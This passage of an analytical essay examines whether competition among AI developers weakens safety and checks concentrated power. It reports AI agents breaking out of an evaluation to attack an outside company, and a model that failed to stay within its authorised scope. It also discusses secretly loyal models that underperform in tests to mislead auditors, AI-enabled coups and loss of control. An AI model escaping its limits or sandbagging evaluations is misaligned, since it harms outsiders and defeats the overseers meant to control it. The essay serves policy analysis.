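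From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent group and 56 per cent of the time in the 60 and 90 per cent groups. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 than at 60 per cent, but they found practically no difference (0.03 standard deviations). They had also predicted that people's general taste for risk would affect their choices, but found no sign that it did. They added the 10 per cent group later, and it differed from the others by about a third of a standard deviation, which was barely statistically significant.

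The opponent's previous choice was a better predictor. In one of the simpler analyses, the odds that a participant chose Unsafe were 2.4 times as high if the opponent had done so in the previous round. For someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, that would mean choosing it about 70 per cent of the time. In analyses that let the effects interact, the ratio was 1.8 to 1.9 when the participant had last played Safe. In the type of analysis that the researchers had registered in advance, the ratio was only 1.3 and narrowly missed significance.

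The finding in the title is much weaker. Four of the main analyses included the players' positions in the race, and only one found a significant effect of falling behind. In that analysis, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but only after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe. If the participant had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was to lower those odds.

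The experiment can't establish that competition makes people less careful, because everyone in it had a competitor. It also left out harm to others, since only a winner could suffer a setback. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the associations as causal. The experiment provides some evidence that recklessness spreads between competitors, but little on whether those who are behind take more risks.

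### What developers have done

Some developers' safety rules take their rivals' behaviour into account. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets out what the company must do before it releases systems with dangerous capabilities. It allows OpenAI to adjust these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly admit the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The clause resembles the behaviour in the experiment, but with more conditions.

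In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the formula $\min(1, \Delta/e)$, in which a developer is only as careful as its lead allows. A reasonable argument for the change is that a careful company that stops while careless ones continue may not make anyone safer, but every developer near the front can make the same argument. Together, these documents show that two leading developers expect competition to affect how cautious they can be, though neither proves that a company has shortened a particular test.

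The events of summer and autumn 2026 are evidence against this. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its report *Path to Astra*. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, also in August, that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic had launched a competing model less than a week earlier.

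No rival had agreed to wait for OpenAI, and on a simple reading of the basic model, a developer in such a close race should have carried on. One explanation is that the danger had become visible and now threatened OpenAI itself, since a company whose agents attack outsiders can expect investigations, lawsuits and nervous customers. That fits Fudenberg and Koh's result that firms hold back when the danger to their own profits is high enough. Most of the pauses were also short, and a two-week delay matters little unless two weeks decide the race. The pauses are good evidence that competition doesn't rule out restraint, but weaker evidence about prevention. The companies stopped after something had gone wrong, and nobody knows how much more testing they would have done beforehand without rivals.

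In September the heads of several companies also endorsed a slower pace for the whole industry. Bueno de Mesquita points out that companies can have selfish reasons to want rules that bind everyone, since such rules free each company from the pressure to keep up.

### A race to the top

Some people reply that developers also compete to be safe. If customers prefer trustworthy AI, the company that provides it gains business and the others have to follow. Supporters call this a race to the top. Miles Brundage made an early version of this point in comments on Bostrom's race model, which appear in *Superintelligence 28*, a post for an online reading group. He doubted that safety and capability conflict. An AI that works closely with people over long periods might have to be safe in order to be useful, and consumers might reward ethical companies. In the basic model, some precautions would then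 raise a team's score instead of lowering it. A commenter on the post replied that this gives no reason to worry less about the other precautions, because effort is most valuable where the incentives are bad.

Rinehart (2026) thinks the evidence now favours the optimists. His main example in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* is Petri, an automated auditor that puts an AI system through realistic conversations and tries to provoke deception, sabotage and other misaligned behaviour. A separate AI system scores the results. Jan Leike, Anthropic's head of alignment, has said that Petri gave the company a measure of alignment to improve on. During 2025 the scores for misaligned behaviour fell sharply even as the systems became more capable, and Rinehart reports progress at Google and OpenAI too.

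The improvement is evidence against a simple race to the bottom, but competition may not have caused it. With more time, developers might have improved further. Rinehart calls xAI "a different story altogether", but it was in the same market as the others, so competitive pressure alone evidently doesn't produce good scores. When a developer uses a test to guide its work, the score can improve faster than the behaviour the test is meant to measure. Rinehart also says the trend may not hold for much more capable systems.

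A race to the top also requires that buyers can tell which product is safer, and often they can. If a coding agent deletes a company's files, the company notices, suffers the damage and can switch to another supplier, so competition should make such faults rarer. But users would probably never notice the difference between a system with a one-in-ten-thousand chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe and one with a one-in-a-million chance. Even those who knew might not pay much extra for the safer system, since most of the harm would fall on other people. The Hugging Face attack happened during an evaluation, before any customer could have judged the system involved.

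Liability could encourage some of the safety effort that buyers can't. Choi and colleagues find that a firm without rivals has the same interest in an early release as society does if the ratio of the harm others bear to the firm's liability equals the ratio of customers' benefit to the firm's profit. If customers gain £3 for every £1 of profit, the firm should pay for a quarter of the total harm. But it couldn't pay even that share of a catastrophe that costs many times what the company is worth. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* offers the partial answer that small and large disasters can come from the same fault in a system, so a company that fears having to pay for the small ones would also do some of the work that prevents the large ones.

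Competition therefore probably affects different kinds of safety work differently. Developers have a commercial reason to fund work that makes a product more reliable in ways that customers notice. Work that mainly takes time, such as a long search for a rare, well-hidden flaw, attracts no extra customers unless someone they trust can verify the result. It is also the easiest work to cut when a rival is about to release a product.

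## How rivals can stop one actor from dominating

Rivals that leave a developer less time for testing can also hinder its attempts to dominate. Political writers recommended using rivals to check power long before AI existed, and they described what a rival needs to do this effectively.

### Madison and Caplan

In 1788 James Madison argued in *The Federalist 51*, an essay defending the proposed US constitution, that people in each branch of government need both the means to resist the other branches and a personal motive to do so. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. He thought members of each branch should have little say in choosing members of the others and should not depend on them for their pay. Madison admitted that the branches could never be equally strong. He expected the legislature to dominate in a republic, so he wanted to divide it into two houses and strengthen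 the executive.

AI companies meet only some of these conditions. They want to beat one another, which gives them a motive, but a company that earned most of its money from one government would not be independent of it. They also lack legal means like a president's power to veto a bill. A company that discovers a rival's plan to seize power can only warn people, sue, or refuse to cooperate. Madison also expected a big republic to contain so many interests that a majority could rarely unite to oppress the rest. Three or four AI companies could reach an agreement much more easily.

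The economist Bryan Caplan applied a similar argument to states in "The totalitarian threat", his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic. Totalitarian governments, which try to remake the people they rule, killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the main ones did not last long. Hitler's government ended in military defeat after less than 13 years, and the Soviet Union and China became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died.

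Caplan argues that a totalitarian regime survives only if its next leaders still believe in it (quoted in his 2005 post on Econlib, an economics website). If freer states exist, the regime must either expose its future leaders to outside influences, which weaken their belief, or fall dangerously behind. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals to keep up with, so it could shut those influences out.

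Bryan Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will arise within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand (Econlib, 2008), though he admitted that this involved guesswork. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, he feared that dangers such as engineered pandemics would encourage states to form unions that favour surveillance.

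Caplan's argument assumes that a rival state stays free and productive, and that a regime needs human successors, a need AI could remove. Davidson and colleagues think the leaders of a coup might stay in power indefinitely by deploying AI systems that keep pursuing the leaders' goals. Such systems could study foreign science without changing their loyalties. Rival states might still defeat the regime in a war, but it might never become less repressive on its own.

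Concentrated power can also make other disasters more likely. Caplan pointed out that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and that people under regimes like his are afraid to pass on bad news. If nobody dares to contradict the head of an AI project, warnings about misalignment could also go unreported or be ignored.

### Three risk factors for a coup

Davidson and colleagues name three things that could make an AI-enabled coup more likely. The first is singular loyalty, where AI systems that have replaced soldiers or officials openly obey one leader. The second is secret loyalty, where that obedience is hidden. The third is exclusive access, where a few people control AI that is far better than anyone else's at tasks such as hacking, political strategy and weapons design.

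Rivals mainly counter exclusive access. They also help against secret loyalties if someone outside the company responsible can examine its systems. They help much less against singular loyalty, because a head of government who wants obedient systems can buy them from any company willing to supply them. Davidson and colleagues therefore say that the risk of a coup is much higher with a single leading project, but still serious with several companies of similar ability.

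These risk factors reinforce one another, so rivals also help indirectly. A chief executive with exclusive access to the best AI research systems could use them to plant a secret loyalty that nobody else was skilled enough to find. If two other companies had comparable systems, the loyalty would be harder to hide.

### How rivals get in the way

Leaders who dismantle a democracy from within have to outmanoeuvre courts, legislatures and opposition parties. In Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that powerful AI could give such a leader a big advantage if opponents are denied similar AI. If there were three comparable developers, the opposition could get legal analysis, strategic advice and help with computer security from a company the leader doesn't control, provided the company was willing to help and the leader couldn't forbid it.

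Having rival AI systems isn't always enough to stop one actor from seizing power. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers in a coup support whoever seems certain to win, because few of them want to fight their own side. A small group can therefore succeed by persuading everyone that it has already won. Davidson suggests that it could be enough for 10 per cent of military AI systems to be secretly loyal to the group, if the other 90 per cent do nothing in a crisis. So systems from rival companies would have to resist actively, for example by refusing illegal orders and telling commanders truthfully who supports whom. It would also be harder to bluff officers who consult several independent AI advisers than officers who all trust the same one.

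Rivals also provide expertise for finding secret loyalties. If one project is far ahead, its staff understand how to plant and detect a loyalty much better than any outside auditor does. They could check their own systems, but they would probably use AI to do so, and that AI might have the same loyalty. Researchers who have built comparable systems elsewhere could do a more trustworthy audit, with tools that don't come from the company being audited. They would need access to the system's internal workings, its training data and preferably its training code. A company is unlikely to give all this to a competitor, so the check probably needs an independent auditor who can hire people and use AI systems from several companies.

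For people outside AI companies and governments, competition makes capable AI easier to get. A company with competitors has to offer good systems at a reasonable price or lose customers. A monopolist has less reason to share its best work. Davidson and colleagues recommend wide access to AI for strategy and general intellectual work, since it would prevent a small group from having a large advantage in planning and persuasion. (Open-weight models would spread access further, though with more danger of misuse.)

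The market won't make every AI capability widely available. Companies will probably keep systems for advanced hacking and weapons research from the public, for good reasons. They also tend to use a model internally for months before releasing it. Even equal access to a model wouldn't give people equal power, because a company with enough computers could run a million copies while a newspaper ran ten.

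A government with several AI suppliers is less exposed to the failure of any one of them. If it buys all its AI from one project, a secret loyalty or a security flaw could affect every system at once, including military ones. Suppose each supplier has a 5 per cent chance of having a secret loyalty, independently of the others. With one supplier, there is a 5 per cent chance that all the government's systems are compromised. With three equal suppliers, that chance falls to 1 in 8,000, but the chance that at least one supplier is compromised rises to 14 per cent. Using three suppliers is therefore safer if the uncompromised systems detect and resist the compromised ones, but more dangerous if a disloyal third of the systems can prevail because the rest do not intervene.

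The figure of 1 in 8,000 also depends on the weapons makers being truly independent of one another. Davidson and colleagues warn that several makers could all use AI from the same project to design their products, and that project could then compromise all of them. They want governments to use several AI projects as well as several manufacturers.

Rivals also make it easier for staff and customers to leave. An engineer who objects to an order can resign and do similar work for a competitor, while under a monopoly she might have to leave the field. A company that can lose half its researchers has to take their objections seriously. Customers can leave too, and the favourite among Cursor's users changes monthly, which suggests that customers in some markets switch readily. Staff would have less influence as AI takes over their work, since a company that no longer needs researchers has little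 to fear from their resignations. Customers would still have influence as long as the company needed their money.

### How large a lead is too large

All these checks work better when the rivals are close. Suppose a leader is $L$ months ahead and capability doubles every $D$ months. At any moment, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is

$$2^{L/D}.$$

Capability here means the amount of expert research that a company's AI systems can do in a day. If capability doubles every year, a company three months behind the leader can do 84 per cent as much research as the leader, which would let it check the leader's work and defend itself fairly well. If capability doubles every month, a company with the same lag can do only an eighth as much.

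But the follower speeds up too. Suppose capability has been doubling every 12 months, that from month 0 each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and that progress hits a limit at 16 times the leader's level in month 0. The leader reaches that limit after four doublings, which take 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months. The follower goes through the same stages three months later.

| Month | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
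|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.84 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 11.25 | 16 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| 12 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 13.5 | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| 14.25 | 16 | 16 | 1 |

Because the follower also accelerates, the leader stays the same number of months ahead until it reaches the limit. The ratio between their capabilities still grows while progress is speeding up, and the follower catches up after the leader reaches the limit. In month 11.25, the leader is 4.8 times as capable as the follower, compared with about 10 times if the follower had kept doubling only once a year. The follower's acceleration helps a great deal, but the leader is still several times as capable for some weeks.

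The lead in months can also change. It shrinks if the follower learns from the leader's products, as DeepSeek apparently did from OpenAI's o1, or if the leader pauses to test. It grows if the follower has fewer computers. For example, if a doubling takes the leader six months and the follower twelve, that doubling adds six months to the lead. Davidson and colleagues add that a company with a large enough lead could extend it by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on its competitors or sabotaging them.

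A lead in AI is more dangerous the faster the leader can use it to take control. If a takeover requires new factories and would take six months, a follower three months behind will, halfway through, have AI as good as the leader's was at the start, and may still be able to stop the takeover. An attack on computer networks might take only days, so the same three-month lead could be a decisive strategic advantage. The follower also has to notice the attempt in time to respond, so catching up in month three does little to stop a takeover if the follower suspects nothing until month six.

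### How close the leading developers are

Public evidence suggests that the best developers are close in capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into its Capabilities Index. According to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra, the top score rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI made all four models, but these scores don't show which developer led between those releases or for how long.

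Another index shows how briefly a company can hold first place. On 7 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 were tied at 53 points on the index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and by the end of the month that model led with 58. But only a few companies take turns in the lead. Davidson and colleagues noted in April 2025 that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever topped the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult test of science questions.

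Revenue pays for researchers and computers. Reuters reported, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026. In late September, Axios put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion, also citing unnamed sources. The figures are two months apart and neither is certain, but they don't suggest that either company can outspend the other.

These comparisons cover only released models, so they are a poor guide to what companies have in-house. If two companies have equal scores, but one releases each model as soon as it works and the other keeps it for six months, the second is six months ahead. The top score on Epoch's index has lately risen by about 14 points a year, so that would be a hidden gap of about 7 points. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can have a newer model than the one it sells. Davidson and colleagues warn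 of a worse case, in which a secretly loyal model deliberately does badly in tests so that outsiders underestimate it. Equal public scores are therefore decent evidence that no company has a large commercial lead, but weak evidence that none has a large lead in AI research.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

In 2026 the US Department of Defense tried to make Anthropic drop limits on military use of its Claude models. The dispute involved the question that rivals seem least able to settle, which is whether a government can get AI that follows any lawful order from its leaders.

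Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the appeals court's account of the facts. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. It refused on 26 February.

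The next day, the government told contractors to stop using Anthropic's products, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop as well, and Hegseth called the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Hegseth made the formal decision on 3 March.

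Anthropic said current models were too unreliable to make lethal decisions on their own, and it worried about the effect of AI surveillance on civil liberties. The department replied, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, that private companies should not dictate how the military operates. This is a serious point, because a company that could veto a democratic government's lawful decisions would have a lot of power that voters could not check.

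In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims and found that the government had punished it for public criticism. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she added that the department was free to choose another supplier. But on 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under a second law that Hegseth had also relied on.

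The two laws define a supply chain risk differently. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". Under the broader definition, the government didn't have to show that Anthropic had bad intentions. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as writing that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why".

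The department's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The department feared that a refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths. The dissenting judge thought that the law also required malicious intent. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

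Rivals may have made it safer for Anthropic to refuse. Days before labelling Anthropic a risk, Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government require companies to supply what it needs for national defence. A government has more reason to use such powers against its only possible supplier than against one of several. Competitors may therefore be part of the reason Anthropic lost a customer rather than its freedom to refuse, although it is unclear whether they influenced the department's choice.

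Other customers and the courts probably protected Anthropic more. Its Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, about 0.3 per cent of $65 billion, so Anthropic could afford to lose it. The order to contractors was much more dangerous, and Anthropic warned that the label could cost it billions. A judge blocked the wider measures, which is closer to Madison's idea of one branch of government restraining another than to market competition.

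Having more AI developers makes it harder for the head of one company to dominate, but it can make it easier for a head of government to find a developer who will obey. Anthropic could refuse to let its own models be used in autonomous weapons, but it couldn't stop the department from buying a rival's. The government goes without a capability only if every company able to supply it refuses. If each supplier independently has an 80 per cent chance of refusing a particular demand, a government with one supplier faces an 80 per cent chance of refusal. With three suppliers, the chance that all of them refuse is only 51 per cent.

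The dispute also weakens one of the safeguards that Davidson and colleagues propose. They recommend limits on government use in suppliers' terms of service, partly because a government can't change those terms on its own. But it can replace the supplier. The phrase "any lawful use" also doesn't exclude singular loyalty, since Davidson says in the interview with Filan that current US law might allow the military to build robots that simply follow the president's instructions. A law requiring military AI to refuse unconstitutional orders would bind every supplier, so the government couldn't avoid it by switching.

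The outcome may also influence other developers. According to *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026), Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands. Competition makes this threat more credible because the Pentagon can punish one company and still get AI from another. A company that expects a competitor to replace it has less reason to refuse, since it would lose the business and the government would get the capability anyway.

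## How a race can itself concentrate power

Rivals limit a developer's power only while they stay close behind it and remain free to oppose it. A race can end both conditions. One developer may win and leave the others unable to resist, in which case the earlier competition would only have delayed its takeover. A government that badly wants to win may also put its own companies under one command long before the race ends.

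### Three barriers to winning

Katzke and Futerman develop this objection for a race between states to build superintelligence, AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all mental work. They borrow two assumptions from people who want the United States to race.

1. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage over every state without it.
2. Governments understand this, act rationally and care above all about their own survival.

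They don't defend these assumptions, but argue that anyone who accepts them should want to avoid the race, because a state would have to get past war, loss of control and a concentration of power at home before it could benefit from winning.

War is a barrier to winning the race because a government that expects a rival to dominate it permanently has reason to strike first, for instance at data centres or chip factories. Rivals that didn't realise what superintelligence could do wouldn't attack, but they wouldn't be racing either, so the leader would have no reason to race them. The leader could try to hide its project, but spies and satellites would probably notice the data centres, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Rivals might also hold off because they expect to win, but that requires a race so close that nobody has time to spare for safety. Espionage makes the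 leader's position worse, since rivals that can steal its research keep up easily and those that can't have more reason to attack.

A state that bombs a rival's data centre to avoid being subjugated is checking that rival's power, as defenders of competition hope it would. The check between states may well work in this scenario, but the attack could start a nuclear war.

Katzke and Futerman take no view of how likely loss of control is in general, but they argue that the first assumption, that AI could give a decisive military advantage, makes it both worse and more likely. It would be worse because a system that can defeat every army can also defeat the state that built it. It would be more likely because progress would be so fast that researchers had very little time to adapt their control methods from one generation of systems to the next. To give a decisive advantage, a system would have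 to be far better than other countries' AI too, which is plausible only if progress is extremely fast at that point.

A state can be moderately optimistic about clearing each barrier and still be unlikely to clear them all. As an invented example, suppose a state is certain to build superintelligence first, has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding war, then an 80 per cent chance of keeping control, and then a 50 per cent chance of remaining a democracy. Its chance of getting what it wanted is only 32 per cent.

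### Power at home

The argument about the winner's own country has three steps.

1. If superintelligence lets a state overpower other states, it also lets whoever controls the system overpower everybody else in that state.
2. Only a few people would control it, such as the heads of a company or part of the national security establishment.
3. A project in a race is hurried and secret, so courts, legislators and the public have little chance to impose limits on those people.

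An American victory in the AI race could destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect. Katzke and Futerman conclude that such a victory would make a coup far more likely and leave democracy dependent on the goodwill of a handful of people.

Superintelligent systems could concentrate power more than nuclear weapons have. An American president can order a nuclear strike, but this hasn't made any president a dictator. A president still needs people to arrest opposition leaders and collect taxes, and those people can refuse. Superintelligent systems could do this work instead. Katzke and Futerman therefore want such systems to put constitutional principles above their operators' orders, though both doubt that any limit could hold against so much power.

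The second step depends on how the project is set up. A legislature could, for example, appoint some of the people who have to approve major uses of the system. The race matters because such arrangements take time and some openness to design. Limits can be added afterwards, as they were in 1946 when Congress voted to put the secretly built atomic bomb under a civilian commission. But the officers who had run that project couldn't have used the bomb to stop Congress. The people controlling a superintelligence might be able to use it to stop a legislature, so the limits would have to be in place before the system exists.

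The argument infers the danger at home from the military advantage abroad. I think the case is stronger than that, because overpowering one's own citizens is easier than overpowering China. Citizens have no nuclear deterrent and no data centres of their own. A government might therefore escape all control at home even if it gains no decisive advantage over its foreign rival.

Katzke and Futerman think the race is avoidable. They model it as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that believes its rival will hold back with probability $p$ expects $10p$ from holding back and $2p + (1 - p) = 1 + p$ from racing. It should therefore hold back whenever $p$ is above 1/9, so even weak evidence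 of the rival's restraint would be enough.

This result assumes that governments count all three barriers as losses. Concentrated power is a loss for citizens, but not necessarily for the president or party leader who would hold it and who decides whether to race. A leader who welcomes that power might value winning alone at more than 10. Restraint would then be much harder to sustain, because such a leader would want to race even against a rival who was certain to hold back.

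### Doubts about the prize

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also oppose racing, but they question whether the winner would dominate at all. A decisive advantage may require a large lead. If AI capability were numbered in levels, a state at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Advocates of racing seem instead to imagine a threshold at which AI defeats anyone with slightly weaker AI.

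Such a lead could be hard to get. Followers can train their models on the outputs of the leader's model, or steal the model itself. AI companies' security was at about level 2 or 3 on a common five-level scale, on which only the top level defends effectively against the most determined attacks by well-resourced states. Rivals could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. And military strength may continue to depend on large numbers of weapons such as drones, which take time to build even with better AI.

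Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that an intelligence explosion could quickly open a large gap between competitors. They argue that it would also make humans more likely to lose control, in which case no state would have the advantage. That is a good reason for a government not to race, but it doesn't reassure anyone worried about dominance, who would then have to fear an AI system instead of a dictator.

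In the view they criticise, a state that races alone gets a payoff of 4, mutual restraint gives each side 3, a mutual race gives each side 2, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. They lower the value of a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers and the value of racing alone to 3 because the prize is doubtful. Racing alone then brings no more than mutual restraint. They intend only the order of these numbers to matter, and they don't say what a state should do if its opponent is certain to race.

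If these doubts are right, rivals are likely to survive the race, which supports the claim that competition limits power. But while a foreign intelligence service might be able to steal a leading model and run it on its country's chips, an opposition party or a newspaper could do neither. Theft therefore does little to limit a government's power over its own people.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, another recent paper, also argues against racing but gives little support to the objection that racing concentrates power. Rendall and colleagues rest their case on three other dangers: being overtaken by a rival, war, and losing control of AI. They fear a rival's dominance and call enduring totalitarian rule a reasonable fear, but they say little about how winning would affect the winner. They only remark in passing, citing Katzke and Futerman, that an American monopoly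 could empower dictators at home.

They do add evidence that the race has not started. The United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government determined to win would be unlikely to do. They also doubt that China is racing, which fits Chan's written testimony to a US House committee that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI throughout the economy, in areas such as manufacturing and healthcare, and not to achieve AGI.

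### How the number of independent actors falls

Even if no one wins, a race can reduce the number of developers or leave them less free. Davidson and colleagues expect rising costs, automated research and government centralisation to reduce the number of leading projects, and they expect fewer people to control each one.

The most ordinary of these causes is cost. *AI-Enabled Coups* cites a 2024 estimate that the largest training run would cost more than $1 billion by the start of 2027, and data centres could cost hundreds of billions. Once a company has trained a model, serving another customer costs little. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) found that this combination gives the market a strong tendency towards natural monopoly, where one firm can supply everybody more cheaply than several can. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) observed that only a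 few companies could still afford to train such models.

A simple calculation shows how costs limit the number of developers. Let $\Pi$ be what all developers together earn in a year before paying for development, and $F$ the yearly cost of staying at the frontier. At most

$$n = \Pi / F$$

developers can cover their costs. If $\Pi$ is $300 billion and $F$ is $50 billion, there is room for six. If earnings double while costs triple, there is room for four, and after another such round for only two. Investors can keep loss-making companies alive for a while, but not indefinitely.

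The pressure toward natural monopoly would exist without a race, but racing makes it worse because the fixed cost of competing, $F$, depends on what competitors spend. When one company doubles its computing power, the others have to follow or fall behind. Each increase makes it more expensive to stay in the race, and the companies with the least money will drop out first.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points to DeepSeek, whose efficient training showed that a lack of money and hardware doesn't permanently keep a developer out of the race. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the best Chinese models are about six and a half months behind the best American ones, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power. But the same article says that Chinese developers couldn't keep up without American help, and that the six leading Chinese developers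 together earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Following may be much cheaper than leading, in which case rising costs would leave few leaders but a larger group not far behind.

Automated research could widen the gaps between competing AI developers, since a lag of a few months matters most during an intelligence explosion. Developers that fall too far behind may lose their customers and investors before they can catch up.

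A government can also deliberately reduce the number of independent actors. In 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Such a programme might merge the companies, but a government can also direct companies without owning them, through contracts, export rules and security requirements. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* notes that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it explains, and that the Pentagon's confrontation with Anthropic brought the question of state control into public view.

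Some of these instruments are already in use. According to *China has subverted the AI race* (Cain, 2026), a US export-control order suspended access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 from soon after its June 2026 launch until 1 July. Cain also describes a largely classified framework that would give the government 30 days to examine new models before their release. Participation is voluntary, and testing whether a model can break into computers doesn't imply that a government is planning a coup. Still, a president who wanted obedience could use a power to delay releases as a threat. The government might also become a part-owner of AI companies, as Deutscher (2026) reported in June in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*. If it held stakes in all the leading companies, they would share an owner and be less independent of both one another and the state.

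Foreign rivalry gives governments a standing justification for such steps. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the large AI companies, says that the logic of an arms race makes any limit on corporate power look like a threat to national security. It adds that promoting national monopolies doesn't necessarily make a country more competitive. There is also no agreed point at which the emergency would end. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead over China the United States would need before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, but American policy suggested an implicit one, "the larger, the better". A government that takes powers until it has won could therefore keep them for a very long time.

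### Fewer people inside each project

Even when many companies compete, access to the best systems can be limited to a few people inside each one. Davidson and colleagues note that employees have been able to use models with few safety restrictions, but they expect developers to limit this access as the systems become more dangerous. A chief executive could demand an exemption citing productivity, and a head of state could demand one citing national security. Once AI does the research, human researchers no longer need access, which could leave a few executives in charge of a huge AI workforce.

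Racing encourages AI companies to let fewer people see their best models, for fear of espionage. It also encourages them to rely less on human researchers, because a company that insists on using them may lose to one that doesn't.

Suppose each person who knows what a project's AI systems are doing would independently report a plot with a probability of only 1 per cent. If 500 people know, the chance that nobody reports it is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7 per cent. If ten people know, it is about 90 per cent. Colleagues influence one another and plotters choose whom to tell, but the difference is so large that a plot known to only a few people would probably still be much less likely to be reported. Five companies with ten insiders each would still lack the safeguard of many potential whistleblowers, and any of these small groups could try to seize power, though it would face four others with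 similar AI.

### When the check survives

Defenders of competition can reply that most of this concerns races that only one actor can win, not ongoing rivalry. Katzke and Futerman's own reasoning supports this. They think gradual progress is unlikely to produce a decisive advantage, because the losing states would see it coming and the technology would spread across borders in the meantime. They also say a state can try to keep a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

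*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) gives some formal support for separating the prize from the rivalry. In its main example, three racing companies get through the takeoff, the period of fastest AI progress, in 18 months, compared with 69 under a common rule. Most of the difference comes from the contest for the prize. If every company published its discoveries immediately, they would all slow to the coordinated pace without a rule. Bostrom's warning that openness makes races more dangerous concerns openness that narrows the leads but keeps the prize in place, whereas complete and immediate sharing leaves no lead to win. The 18-month figure depends on the model's calibration, which assumes that racing companies put half their computing power into research.

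Racing can weaken the check on power even when the number of rivals and the gap between them in months stay the same, because a given lag is a larger share of a shorter takeoff. By the same figures, a follower six and a half months behind would trail by more than a third of an 18-month takeoff, but by less than a tenth of a 69-month one.

The reply is a good answer to Katzke and Futerman, but it doesn't cover every way power can become concentrated. Rising costs can drive companies out of a market that has no finish line, and automation can leave a few people in charge of a company that isn't racing anybody. A government can take over its country's AI industry because it wrongly believes a foreign rival is racing. Whether competition limits power therefore depends on at least three conditions, and the failure of any one can be enough to remove the check.

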